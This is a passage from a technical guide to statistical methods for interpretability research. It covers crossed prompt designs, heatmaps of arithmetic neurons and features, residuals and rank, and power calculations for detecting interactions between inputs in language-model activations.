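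The colon is therefore the natural choice for testing whether alcohol changes how the model prepares to answer. A token at the end of the message is better for studying how the model interprets the user's situation. A token in the first sentence would be useless for either question, because the second sentence has not yet appeared.

Position can also be a factor. Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations in which the human's and the assistant's emotions varied independently, and built separate vectors for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns. The vectors for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns closely resembled those for the human's emotion on the human's turns. Both sets were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking. The vectors therefore grouped by whether the emotion belonged to the current speaker, which depends on both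 whose emotion it is and whose turn it is.

The layer matters because a model may combine two inputs only after several steps. When Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts containing 1000 mg and 8000 mg, early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed. The difference in the "terrified" vector grew in later layers and was pronounced at the colon.

Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, measured this for a true crossed design, and it is the most careful recent example. The prompts assign colours to two people, as in "Lina is red and Niko is blue", and ask about one of them. Shu varied the two colours independently, kept the rest of the prompt fixed, and always read the activations at the same token. This gave four lists of activations for each pair of names, which Shu split into an average and three further parts:

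activations = average + a × A + b × B + a × b × I

Here a and b are +1 or −1 depending on each person's colour. A and B are the main effects of the two colours, and I is their interaction, whose sign depends on whether the colours match. The interaction's share is its squared length divided by the sum of the squared lengths of A, B and I.

In three small models, this share was between 9% and 22% in an early layer and between 49% and 82% in a middle one. A researcher who read only the early layer would have found mostly separate effects of the two colours. The rise did not occur on prompts that varied the grammatical number of two nouns, where the share stayed below 10% at every depth Shu sampled. These figures describe the whole list of activations, so they do not identify a particular feature that responds to the combination.

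### Repeating the grid over templates

Every template should fill every cell of the grid. Otherwise, differences in wording could be mistaken for an effect of the drink. The researcher can then calculate the interaction within each template and check whether it is similar across templates.

New wordings are much more informative than new items in the same wording, at least in the case that *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined. Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each test wording with each ordinary-use wording, keeping the task text identical. Each of the 36 pairings produced a direction intended to represent whether the model was being tested. Directions from the same pairing but different halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction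 and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different pairings had a similarity of only 0.37.

The wording even changed the conclusion about model size. Noël scored four models of different sizes with each direction. Larger models scored higher with 21 of the pairings and lower with the other 15. Four models is a small sample, but the trends for individual pairings largely held when Noël repeated the calculation on separate halves of the test items.

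For the Tylenol grid, a hundred variations like changing "back pain" to "knee pain" would therefore add little. A better set would include a question to a pharmacist, a message to a friend, a diary entry and a request for advice. How many are enough depends on how much the interaction varies between them, which is assessed in the statistical test.

### Fixing the analysis before looking

The design leaves many decisions open, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the results can usually find a grid that fits the hypothesis. Small choices also affect the results. Noël reconstructed a published analysis in 12 ways, all consistent with its description, that differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to cut long prompts. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other source.

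The plan should therefore state the feature, layer, token position, levels and templates, the rule for dropping prompts, and the contrast that will decide the question. If the best layer is unknown, the researcher can choose it using one set of templates and run the test on another. *Representation Without Control* used this kind of split. It built a direction at one layer from 756 matched pairs of prompts, froze it, and evaluated it on other prompts, including 40 pairs written by a different language model.

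*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) goes further and records its predictions in advance. It predicted whether raising or lowering each of two internal units of the model Qwen3-4B, one at a time, would favour the number 17 over 23. The predictions covered 12 existing prompts and six new ones. Of the 72 changes, 70 had the predicted effect. The other two had effects below the minimum size specified in the plan. The paper labels its later analyses as unplanned, so readers can give them less weight.

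### A two-by-two study of formality and emotion

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2025) is one of the few studies to use a crossed design on dictionary features meant to represent combinations. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second network learned to predict the SAE's reconstruction error, partly from products of the SAE's features. Another SAE then divided this interaction pathway into 7,500 secondary features.

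Each prompt was either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Claflin ranked the secondary features by how much their activation varied across these four conditions. Feature 4022 had the largest F statistic, which compares variation between conditions with variation within them (F = 26.72, p = 3 × 10⁻⁹).

Claflin then clamped this feature, forcing it to a multiple of its normal activation, and measured the change in the model's scores for 12 words. There were three words for each combination of formality and emotion, such as "profoundly" (formal, emotional) and "yeah" (casual, neutral). The methods section lists multiples of 0, 1, 4 and −4, but the results cover only −4, 0 and 4. The formality and emotion of the words interacted in their effect on the scores (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). Clamping a feature that did not vary across the conditions produced no such interaction, and neither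 did changing only the linear part of the second network.

The first result is weaker because the feature was chosen as the most variable of 7,500 on these same prompts, so it will look more sensitive on them than on new ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, since multiplying the p-value by 7,500 still gives only about 0.00002. But the feature may respond to some peculiarity of these texts, and its true sensitivity is probably lower than measured. The ranking also did not select for interaction, since a feature that responds only to emotion would also vary across the four conditions and could rank highly.

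The clamping result uses a different grid, whose factors describe the output words. It suggests that the feature influences some kinds of words more than separate effects of formality and emotion would predict, but it does not establish that the feature responds to a combination in the prompt. Each cell has only three words, so one unusual word could also produce the interaction. The words in the casual, emotional cell ("totally", "literally" and "absolutely") are also not obviously emotional.

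The interaction is about equally significant at all three clamping levels, with p-values between 0.026 and 0.040. This could happen if the feature had a proportional effect on the scores, because the F statistic stays the same when the effect and the noise grow together. It could also happen if the interaction came from the choice of words and had little to do with the feature. The direction and size of the contrast at each level would help distinguish between these explanations. Claflin gives sizes of 0.0007, 0.0001 and 0.0004 for −4, 0 and 4. These increase with distance from the normal level of 1, but they are weak evidence without signs or units.

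A new set of prompts and a longer list of words would make a much stronger test. Shu tried the first of these, finding the main direction of the colour interaction with 128 groups of names and then applying it unchanged to 64 groups with different names. That direction accounted for 80% to 89% of the interaction's squared size in the new groups, depending on the model.

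## Reading a heatmap over two inputs

A researcher can test a model on every addition problem with two numbers from 0 to 99, because there are only 10,000 of them. For most other pairs of factors, a researcher can test only a few levels of each. The addition results fit on a heatmap, with one number along each axis and the colour of each cell showing the activation of a neuron or feature. The shape of the coloured region often reveals which property of the two numbers the neuron or feature responds to.

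### Matching neurons to patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, drew heatmaps like this for neurons in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was a problem such as "226 − 68 =", with one of the four basic operations and two numbers (the operands) between 0 and 300.

Researchers studying arithmetic in language models looked for the neurons that most affect the answer. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from another problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, or 3,200 for each operation. They then plotted each neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of operands. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180,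 whichever operands produced it.

The team grouped the patterns into types. A neuron might respond when an operand or the result lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number (even numbers leave 0 when divided by 2), or contains certain digits. Other neurons respond when the two operands are equal or, in division, when the result is one of a few unrelated numbers.

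A program then matched neurons to patterns. If a pattern covered k pairs of operands, the program took the k pairs on which the neuron responded most strongly and calculated what share belonged to the pattern. A share of at least 0.6 counted as a match. For neurons that promote the result directly, the program first multiplied each activation by how strongly the neuron's output favours the correct answer. The program matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one pattern.

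Nikankin and colleagues had no known correct labels to calibrate the threshold, so they chose 0.6 by estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches different values would give. The threshold is less strict for patterns that cover more pairs. A neuron with no preference for even numbers would still score about 0.5 on the pattern "even first operand", because about half of all pairs fit it, but a neuron with no preference for a pattern that covers 1% of pairs would score about 0.01 on it. The 91% may therefore include some loose matches to broad patterns. The labels also don't show whether the operands interact, since a neuron that matches a range for each operand might need both in range or respond to either.

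An ablation test gave the labels some causal support. For each pattern, Nikankin and colleagues set all the matching neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the pattern and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on the others. They attribute the modest drop to two causes: some neurons do not respond to every problem their pattern covers, and several other patterns also support each answer. Accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from many patterns that fit a particular problem than when they removed the same number from unrelated patterns.

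They concluded that the models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" and have no single algorithm for it. Within months, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed one. They described the pre-activation of each important neuron in GPT-J as a sum of straight lines and cosine waves in a, b and a + b, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real values with the fitted ones and ablated all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance that the real values gave. On their account, the model represents each number as a position on several circles and adds two numbers by rotating these positions, like the hand of a clock.

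The two accounts are partly compatible. A wave with a period of 5 or 10 produces a heatmap that a pattern-matcher would label as a remainder or a last digit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which applies the phrase "bag of heuristics" to another task, points out that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in the same model. The 2024 labels usefully catalogue the heatmaps' shapes, but they are weak evidence that no algorithm produces those shapes.

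### Stripes, diagonals, blocks and lattices

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues drew heatmaps for transcoder features instead of neurons. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. Each heatmap therefore completely describes the feature's activation at that position on these prompts.

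The table lists five rules that a feature might follow and the averages each would produce if the activation were 1 where the rule holds and 0 elsewhere. In the heatmap, a labels the rows and b labels the columns.

| Shape | Rule | Row averages | Column averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripes | a ends in 6 | 1 in ten rows, 0 in the rest | 0.1 in every column |
| One diagonal | a + b = 95 | 0.01 in 96 rows, 0 in the rest | 0.01 in 96 columns, 0 in the rest |
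| Parallel diagonals | a + b ends in 5 | 0.1 in every row | 0.1 in every column |
| Block | a is 30–39 and b is 50–59 | 0.1 in ten rows, 0 in the rest | 0.1 in ten columns, 0 in the rest |
| Regular lattice | a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | 0.1 in ten rows, 0 in the rest | 0.1 in ten columns, 0 in the rest |

A stripe means that the feature responds to only one of the two numbers. There is no interaction, and the averages along the stripes show the full size of the effect.

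A diagonal means that the feature responds to the sum of the two inputs. In subtraction, pairs with the same result lie along the opposite diagonal. The heatmap for the rule "a + b ends in 5" is a larger version of the XOR table. All 200 of its row and column averages are 0.1, so an analyst who looked only at averages would conclude that the feature ignores both numbers.

A block means that the feature responds only when each number lies in its own particular range, and a lattice means that it responds only when each number has its own required last digit. Both patterns are conjunctive, because both numbers must meet their conditions. The row and column averages identify the right rows and columns but show only a tenth of the true strength. A feature that responded with 0.1 to either number alone would have nearly the same averages.

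A block and a lattice differ only in the order of the rows and columns. If the analyst sorts both numbers by last digit, the 100 scattered points of the lattice form a solid block. Many factors outside arithmetic have no natural order, so a grid of drugs against drinks could show a block, a lattice or scattered points depending on how the analyst arranges the names.

A heatmap can look diagonal even when the two inputs, a and b, don't interact. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a neuron whose pre-activation was close to 1.18a + 1.31b. Its heatmap brightens steadily from one corner to the opposite corner, so the lines of equal brightness run diagonally. But each step in a adds the same amount whatever b is, so the effects are additive. An interaction would appear as a ridge, where the activation rises and then falls as the sum increases.

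### The lookup feature for 6 and 9

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". Some features track the approximate size of the answer, while others compute its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that the team labelled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. This feature activates features for a sum that ends in 5.

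The team calls it a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. These entries supply a step the model needs, because a unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot, in general, detect a sum directly from the two numbers.

To test the path, the team suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their normal values. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the lookup feature and the later last-digit features weakened, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate-size features were mostly unaffected, which explains why the answer stayed in the nineties. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9.

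By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing either input weakened the lookup feature, as expected of a feature that needs both digits. This result is more dependable, and it is causal evidence, which a heatmap cannot provide.

Other interventions gave further evidence that the two paths are separate. Suppressing the approximate-size features for either number did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing "_6 + _9" spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, which suggests that the model still represented the sum's approximate size but not its last digit. All of these results come from a single addition problem.

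### Subtracting the row and column means

When a heatmap contains both main effects and an interaction, the main effects can make the interaction hard to see. A standard way to isolate it is to calculate a residual for each cell:

residual = cell − mean of its row − mean of its column + mean of the whole grid

If the two effects are additive, every residual is zero. In the earlier invented grid, with six amounts and a condition that was absent or present, the effects are not additive, so some residuals are nonzero. The grid's overall mean is 0.2.

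| | Amounts 1 to 4 | Amounts 5 and 6 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, condition absent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Activation, condition present | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Column mean | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Residual, condition absent | +0.1 | −0.2 | |
| Residual, condition present | −0.1 | +0.2 | |

For a high amount with the condition present, the residual is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2. The feature responds in only two of the 12 cells, yet none of the residuals is zero. The residuals in every row and every column must add up to zero, so a positive residual in one cell requires negative residuals in others. A reader who mistook the residuals for activations would think that the feature also responds to a low amount without the condition.

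The subtraction does not change the interaction contrast. Calculated from the residuals, it is (0.2 + 0.2) − (−0.1 − 0.1) = 0.6, as in the original grid. It is therefore sensible to always print the residuals next to the activations.

Another option is to subtract a reference row and column instead of the means. With amount 1 and no condition as the reference, the result is 0.6 in the two cells where the feature responds and zero everywhere else. This matches the intuitive reading, but only because the feature is at its resting level in the reference cell. With amount 6 and the condition present as the reference, the 0.6 would appear in the four cells with a low amount and no condition.

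Squaring the deviations and adding them up over all 12 cells divides the variance of the grid into three parts.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.12 | 20% |
| Amount | 0.24 | 40% |
| Interaction | 0.24 | 40% |

Neither input has any effect unless the other is at the right level. The main effects still account for 60% of the variance, because the two high cells raise the average of their row and of their columns, and the main effects of condition and amount are calculated from those averages. A large share for the main effects therefore doesn't show that the inputs act mostly on their own.

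The variance split also depends on how many levels the researcher includes. In the two-by-two AND table, each main effect and the interaction account for a third of the variance. In the lattice of numbers ending in 6 and 9, where only a tenth of the rows and columns qualify, each main effect accounts for 9% and the interaction for 82%. Yet both grids show a response only when both conditions hold. Interaction shares are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different levels, and a small share does not rule out a conjunctive feature. A separate significance test is needed to tell whether the interaction is larger than noise would produce.

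### Separable grids

Some interactions produce a separable grid, in which each response is the product of a curve for one input and a curve for the other. These are called tuning curves, a term from neuroscience for curves that show how a cell's response varies with one property of a stimulus. For the lattice, one curve is 1 for numbers ending in 6 and 0 for all others, and the other is 1 for numbers ending in 9 and 0 for all others.

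Singular value decomposition measures how close a grid comes to this. It rewrites the grid as a sum of layers, each of which is separable:

cell (i, j) = s1 × u1(i) × v1(j) + s2 × u2(i) × v2(j) + …

Here u1 and v1 are the tuning curves of the first layer, scaled to a standard length, and s1 is its strength. The first layer captures as much of the grid as possible, the next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first layer's share is s1² divided by the sum of all the squared strengths. The rank is the number of layers with non-zero strength, so a separable grid has rank one.

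Stripes, blocks and lattices have rank one, but diagonal patterns have higher rank. The rule "a + b = 95" requires 96 rank-one layers of equal strength, so the first layer captures about 1% of the grid. The rule "a + b ends in 5" requires ten equal layers, so the first captures 10%.

A grid can be separable without being additive. The earlier responses of 1, 2, 2 and 4 form a grid of rank one even though their interaction contrast is nonzero, while the additive table has rank two. A grid of rank one has no interaction on the multiplicative scale, and checking the rank, unlike computing the ratio, still works when cells are zero.

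A smooth diagonal pattern is much simpler than a sharp one. A wave in the sum with a period of 10 needs only two layers, by a standard identity:

cos(2π(a + b)/10) = cos(2πa/10) × cos(2πb/10) − sin(2πa/10) × sin(2πb/10)

A network could therefore build a response to the sum from a few separable pieces. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that models use such identities but could not isolate the computation.

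Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) have since found neurons that resemble such pieces. Their paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron in this model calculates two weighted sums, the gate and the up value, then applies an activation function to the gate and multiplies the result by the up value. The team drew separate heatmaps for the gate and the up value. On questions such as what time it will be four hours after 13:00, the gate responded to one input and the up value to the other in about 17 of the 28 neurons. For example, one neuron's gate responded to hours that are multiples of five, which gave horizontal stripes. Its up value responded when the number of hours to add was one more than a multiple of five, which gave vertical stripes. Multiplying the two produces a lattice. A neuron is separable by construction if its gate depends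 only on one input and its up value only on the other.

On ordinary addition problems, however, both parts of all 28 neurons responded to both numbers. The product of two mixed heatmaps can have a high rank, so here the shape of the final activation has to be measured.

The rank should be calculated after subtracting the resting level. The first layer of the XOR table captures 50% of the table. Adding 10 to every cell doesn't change how the inputs combine, but the first layer then captures 99.8%, because it mostly describes the constant. In the six-by-two grid, the first layer captures 97.5% of the raw activations and 100% of what remains after subtracting the resting level of 0.1.

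### Display faults

The range of the colour scale can change the apparent pattern. The additive table, for example, has responses of 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the scale stops at 1, the cells with 1 and 2 look the same and the heatmap appears to show OR. If the scale starts at 1, the cells with 0 and 1 look the same and it appears to show AND. Feucht and colleagues limited the colour scale in one figure to values between −2 and 2 to make the pattern easier to see, and said so in the caption. Readers need to know about such a limit to allow for it, even when the plotting software set it automatically.

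Many programs scale each heatmap's colours to its own range of values, so a feature that peaks at 0.02 looks as strong as one that peaks at 2. Using one colour scale for all the heatmaps in a comparison prevents this. Where activations can be negative, as in Llama's neurons, zero should have a neutral colour so that a strong negative response does not look like no response.

Smoothing is especially harmful to lattices. Any ten-by-ten window on the lattice for 6 and 9 contains exactly one active cell, so averaging over such windows makes every value in the heatmap 0.01. Leaving out levels can also hide a lattice. A researcher who tested only multiples of ten would find no response.

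Missing cells distort a heatmap's row and column averages. Nikankin and colleagues left out problems with negative results, so their subtraction heatmaps have values only where the first operand is at least as large as the second. The row for 10 therefore averages over second operands from 0 to 10, while the row for 300 averages over those from 0 to 300. A difference between the two averages could come entirely from the second operand, the same confounding that affects natural text.

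A cell that averages few examples looks the same as one that averages many. For example, one of Feucht and colleagues' plots averages each neuron's activation over all problems with the same sum. With operands from 1 to 100, 100 problems sum to 101, but only one sums to 2. Averaging by sum can also hide an interaction between the operands. The team found a neuron that responds only when both numbers are even, and in this kind of plot it would seem to respond at about half strength to every even sum.

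The problem is worse with natural text, where activations vary within each cell. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the mean of 100 texts has a standard error of 0.03, but the mean of a cell with one text has a standard error of 0.3. Printing the number of texts in each cell lets readers judge how reliable its mean is. Empty cells should stay blank. Colouring them as zero would make untested combinations look like ones that produced no response, and the feature could seem conjunctive only because data are missing.

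### Whether the patterns persist

A complete grid for "calc: a+b=" covers only one wording of one task. Two studies from 2026 checked whether the same neurons behave similarly on other prompts.

Feucht and colleagues compared ordinary addition with questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses largely the same neurons in layer 18 for all four tasks. Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

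Each neuron's heatmaps were similar across the three calendar and clock tasks. One neuron's up value was negative when the input was seven hours after 06:00 or seven months after June. Because its pattern repeats every ten numbers, the neuron also responded to seventeen hours after 16:00. The heatmaps for addition are less similar, because neurons that divide the inputs between gate and up value on the other tasks mix them in addition. Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, published a plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that lets readers compare single-neuron heatmaps across the four tasks. The study covers only one model.

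Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They found the important neurons in each format separately, then labelled those common to all three formats using Nikankin and colleagues' method and threshold.

In Llama-3-8B, the patterns of these neurons were similar across the three formats but often not identical. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same set of pattern types in all three formats. The figure was 54% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the others. This test is strict because a neuron can have several labels and fails if any one changes, which can happen when a score moves only from 0.61 to 0.59. A less strict measure, the number of labels a neuron has in both of two formats divided by the number it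 has in either, averaged 0.75.

Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the model got right in code or words but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations came from a run with the same two numbers, so they may already have contained the right answer. The experiment is strong evidence that later layers use these neurons in the same way in every format. A neuron's heatmap could still differ between symbols and word problems, so a researcher who needs a heatmap for word problems should make one from word problems.

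## Testing whether an effect depends on the second input

Noise makes the residuals in a heatmap differ from zero even when the two inputs do not interact. This noise comes from differences in wording or topic among the prompts within a cell. Running the same prompt twice adds no information, because the network gives the same activation each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A test of the interaction therefore assesses whether it would also appear in other prompts of the same kind.

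### The two-way model and its tests

Suppose each cell of the grid contains n prompts. The two-way model describes the activation on each prompt as

activation = μ + A(i) + B(j) + AB(i, j) + noise

where μ is the overall mean, A(i) is the deviation for amount i, B(j) is the deviation for the condition (absent or present), and AB(i, j) is the residual left after subtracting the row and column means. The noise has the same standard deviation, σ, in every cell. Because every cell has its own term, the model assumes nothing about the shape of the interaction. Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2018), in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models*, recommend a model of this kind when both factors have only a few distinct values.

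The overall interaction test compares the size of the AB terms with the noise. For a grid with a rows and b columns,

F = [n × (sum of squared AB terms) / ((a − 1) × (b − 1))] / (variance within cells)

and F is close to 1 on average when there is no interaction. In the invented grid of six amounts and two conditions, the squared AB terms add up to 0.24. Take 20 prompts per cell and a σ of 0.6, as large as the effect itself. If the sample means match the grid, F is (20 × 0.24 / 5) / 0.36 = 2.67, which exceeds the 5% threshold of about 2.25.

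A significant F means that the condition's effect varies with the amount, but it doesn't show where the effect changes. To find out, the researcher estimates the simple effect of the condition at each amount. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, show that with discrete levels this requires only differences in means. Each difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n), or 0.19 in the example, so the effect of 0.6 at amounts 5 and 6 has a z (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 3.16.

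If the condition had no effect at any level, the chance of at least one false positive in six tests would be about 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of levels, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.64. Esarey and Sumner, in *Corrigendum to “Marginal Effects in Interaction Models”*, conclude that uncorrected level-by-level intervals are overconfident when researchers test the levels separately, but appropriate when they test the hypotheses jointly.

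If the researcher predicted in advance which levels would respond, a planned contrast is better than either approach. For the grid, it is the average simple effect at amounts 5 and 6 minus the average at amounts 1 to 4. With m responding levels out of k, its standard error is

σ × √(2/n) × √(1/m + 1/(k − m))

which gives a z of 3.65 in the example. This one comparison contains the whole interaction in the grid, whereas the F test also allows for four other patterns that the hypothesis never predicted. The advantage disappears if the researcher picks the levels after looking at the heatmap, because the contrast then has an unfair head start.

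Liu and colleagues also point out that a difference between simple effects means different things in experiments and in observed data. In a factorial experiment, where the researcher sets both inputs, the difference shows that one input changes the effect of the other. In observed data, it may only show that the effect differs between groups that also differ in other ways. A grid of written prompts supports the causal reading as long as the matched sentences differ only in the two inputs, but a sample of natural text usually doesn't support it.

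### Why comparing significance levels is not enough

Suppose a researcher tests the effect of bleach once with ammonia and once without, and finds p = 0.01 and p = 0.3. These results don't show that bleach matters only when ammonia is present, because neither test compares the two effects.

Gelman and Stern (2006) described this error in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, and Gelman also illustrated it in a blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*. Suppose one experiment gives an effect of 25 and another gives an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not, since it equals its standard error. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is not significant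 either (z = 1.1).

The problem arises even when the two p-values are far apart. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman calculates that if two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, their estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors. The shortcut often produces false interactions. If bleach has the same effect with and without ammonia, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, then exactly one of the two tests will be significant 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. With a 50% chance of detection, this happens half the time.

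Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often researchers make this mistake. They reviewed 513 articles on behavioural, systems and cognitive neuroscience from five leading journals, and found 157 that compared effects in a way that could lead to the error. Of these, 78 tested the interaction, and 79 made the error at least once by comparing significance levels instead. In another 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience, they found none that compared effect sizes correctly and at least 25 that made the error.

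Some of the 79 articles may have reached correct conclusions. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing interaction would have been significant in about a third of them. They could not tell for the other two thirds, where the non-significant effect was always in the same direction as the significant one.

One of their examples transfers easily to interpretability. Researchers find that damage to one brain area impairs memory, find no significant impairment after damage to two neighbouring areas, and conclude that the first area has a specific role, without testing whether the effects differ between areas. A claim that only one of several features responds to a pair of inputs likewise requires a test of the difference between the features.

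Ordinary error bars also can't show whether the effect depends on the second input when the same templates fill every cell. As Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out, these error bars don't account for the correlation between repeated measurements. A template that produces high activations will do so in all four cells, and that shared part cancels out of the interaction contrast. It is better to plot the contrast itself with its own confidence interval.

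The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant simple effect as zero. To show that a feature is conjunctive, the researcher has to choose in advance the largest effect that counts as negligible, say 0.05, and check that the confidence interval for the simple effect of each input without the other lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. If an interval includes zero but extends beyond either limit, the test doesn't establish whether the feature is conjunctive.

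### How many prompts an interaction needs

Each cell mean has variance σ²/n. In a two-by-two grid, the interaction contrast adds or subtracts four cell means, so its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is 2σ/√n. A main effect uses the same four means, each multiplied by a half, so its standard error is σ/√n, half that of the interaction contrast.

For a feature that follows the AND table, with a response of h when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, this makes no difference:

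- main effect: z = (h/2) / (σ/√n) = h√n / (2σ)
- interaction: z = h / (2σ/√n) = h√n / (2σ)

The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect but is also twice as large, so the two tests have the same power. A test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If σ equals h, the tests of the main effect and the interaction both reach 80% power with 32 prompts per cell. The test of the simple effect of one input with the other present needs only 16, because that effect has size h and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

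Sparse features often break the assumption of equal noise. If a feature is always zero in three cells, all the variation is in the fourth. The main effect, the interaction and the simple effect in the presence of the other input then all have the same z, h√n/σ, and each tests whether y11 is above zero.

These figures seem to conflict with Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), which assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The interaction also has twice the standard error, so its z is a quarter as large, and the sample has to be 4² = 16 times as large to compensate. A study with 80% power for the main effect would have only 10% power for such an interaction, and the estimates that did reach significance would average more than three times the true size.

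Gelman's 2023 explanation of the same claim varies the assumption. If a treatment has effects of 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the interaction needs 16 times the sample. With effects of 10 and 30 it needs 4 times, and with effects of 0 and 40 it needs the same sample as the main effect. All three follow from one formula. Writing s0 and s1 for the two simple effects,

sample needed for the interaction / sample needed for the main effect = ((s1 + s0) / (s1 − s0))²

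The AND table has s0 = 0, which makes the ratio 1. The ratio falls below 1 when the simple effects have opposite signs. For XOR, the main effect is zero, so the ratio is also zero and no sample size would be large enough to detect a main effect.

Gelman had in mind psychology and medicine, where a treatment's effect is usually fairly stable between groups. It is right to expect similar stability when testing a hypothesis such as "alcohol strengthens the response of the 'afraid' vector to a large dose", since the vector already responds to dose without alcohol. Such a test could need several hundred prompts per cell. That expectation is too pessimistic for a feature thought to be conjunctive, because its response to one input should depend heavily on the other.

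The coding of the levels affects power as well as the meaning of the coefficients. Gelman simulated 1,000 observations with σ = 10. With levels coded −0.5 and 0.5, the standard errors were 0.63 for each main effect and 1.26 for the interaction. Changing the codes to 0 and 1 left the interaction's standard error at 1.26 but raised the other two to 0.89, because each of those coefficients was now a simple effect, estimated from only half the data.

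### Larger grids and rare combinations

Now let the condition have an effect d at m of the k levels of the other input and none elsewhere. A simple-effect test at one responding level has

z = d / (σ√(2/n))

The main effect of the condition averages over all k levels, which reduces its size to d × m/k and its standard error to σ√(2/(kn)). The z of the simple effect is therefore √k/m times the z of the main effect. For the six-by-two grid, this ratio is √6/2 = 1.22.

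| Test on the six-by-two grid, σ = 0.6 | Result with 20 prompts per cell | Prompts per cell for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of the condition | z = 2.58 | 24 |
| Condition at amount 5, no correction | z = 3.16 | 16 |
| Condition at amount 5, corrected for six levels | z = 3.16 (threshold 2.64) | 25 |
| Overall interaction test | F = 2.67 (threshold 2.25) | 20 |
| Planned contrast, amounts 5 and 6 against the rest | z = 3.65 | 12 |

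After the correction, the simple-effect test needs about as many prompts as the main-effect test, so averaging over a balanced grid loses little power here, but the average doesn't describe what the feature responds to. The planned contrast needs half as many prompts as the main-effect test and less than two thirds as many as the overall test, so it is worth writing down the expected cells beforehand.

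The factor √k/m is larger when fewer levels respond. If only one of 25 levels does, the factor is 5, and the main-effect test needs 25 times as many prompts as an uncorrected test at that level. When noise is equal in every cell, averaging is harmful mainly if the feature responds in only a small part of the grid. If noise occurs only where the feature is active, the simple-effect test loses this advantage, because the inactive levels add no noise to the average.

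Natural text causes much larger losses because the corner is also short of data. Suppose a share p of N texts meets the condition, a share q mentions a high amount, and the two are independent. The standard error of the interaction contrast is then

σ / √(N × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With the earlier shares of 5% and 2%, and σ equal to the effect, 80% power requires about 8,400 texts, of which only about eight would have both inputs. A balanced two-by-two grid needs only 128 prompts for the same power. Detecting the marginal effect of a high amount in the natural sample would take about 160,000 texts, because averaging over the condition also shrinks the effect to a twentieth.

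### Finding where the effect begins

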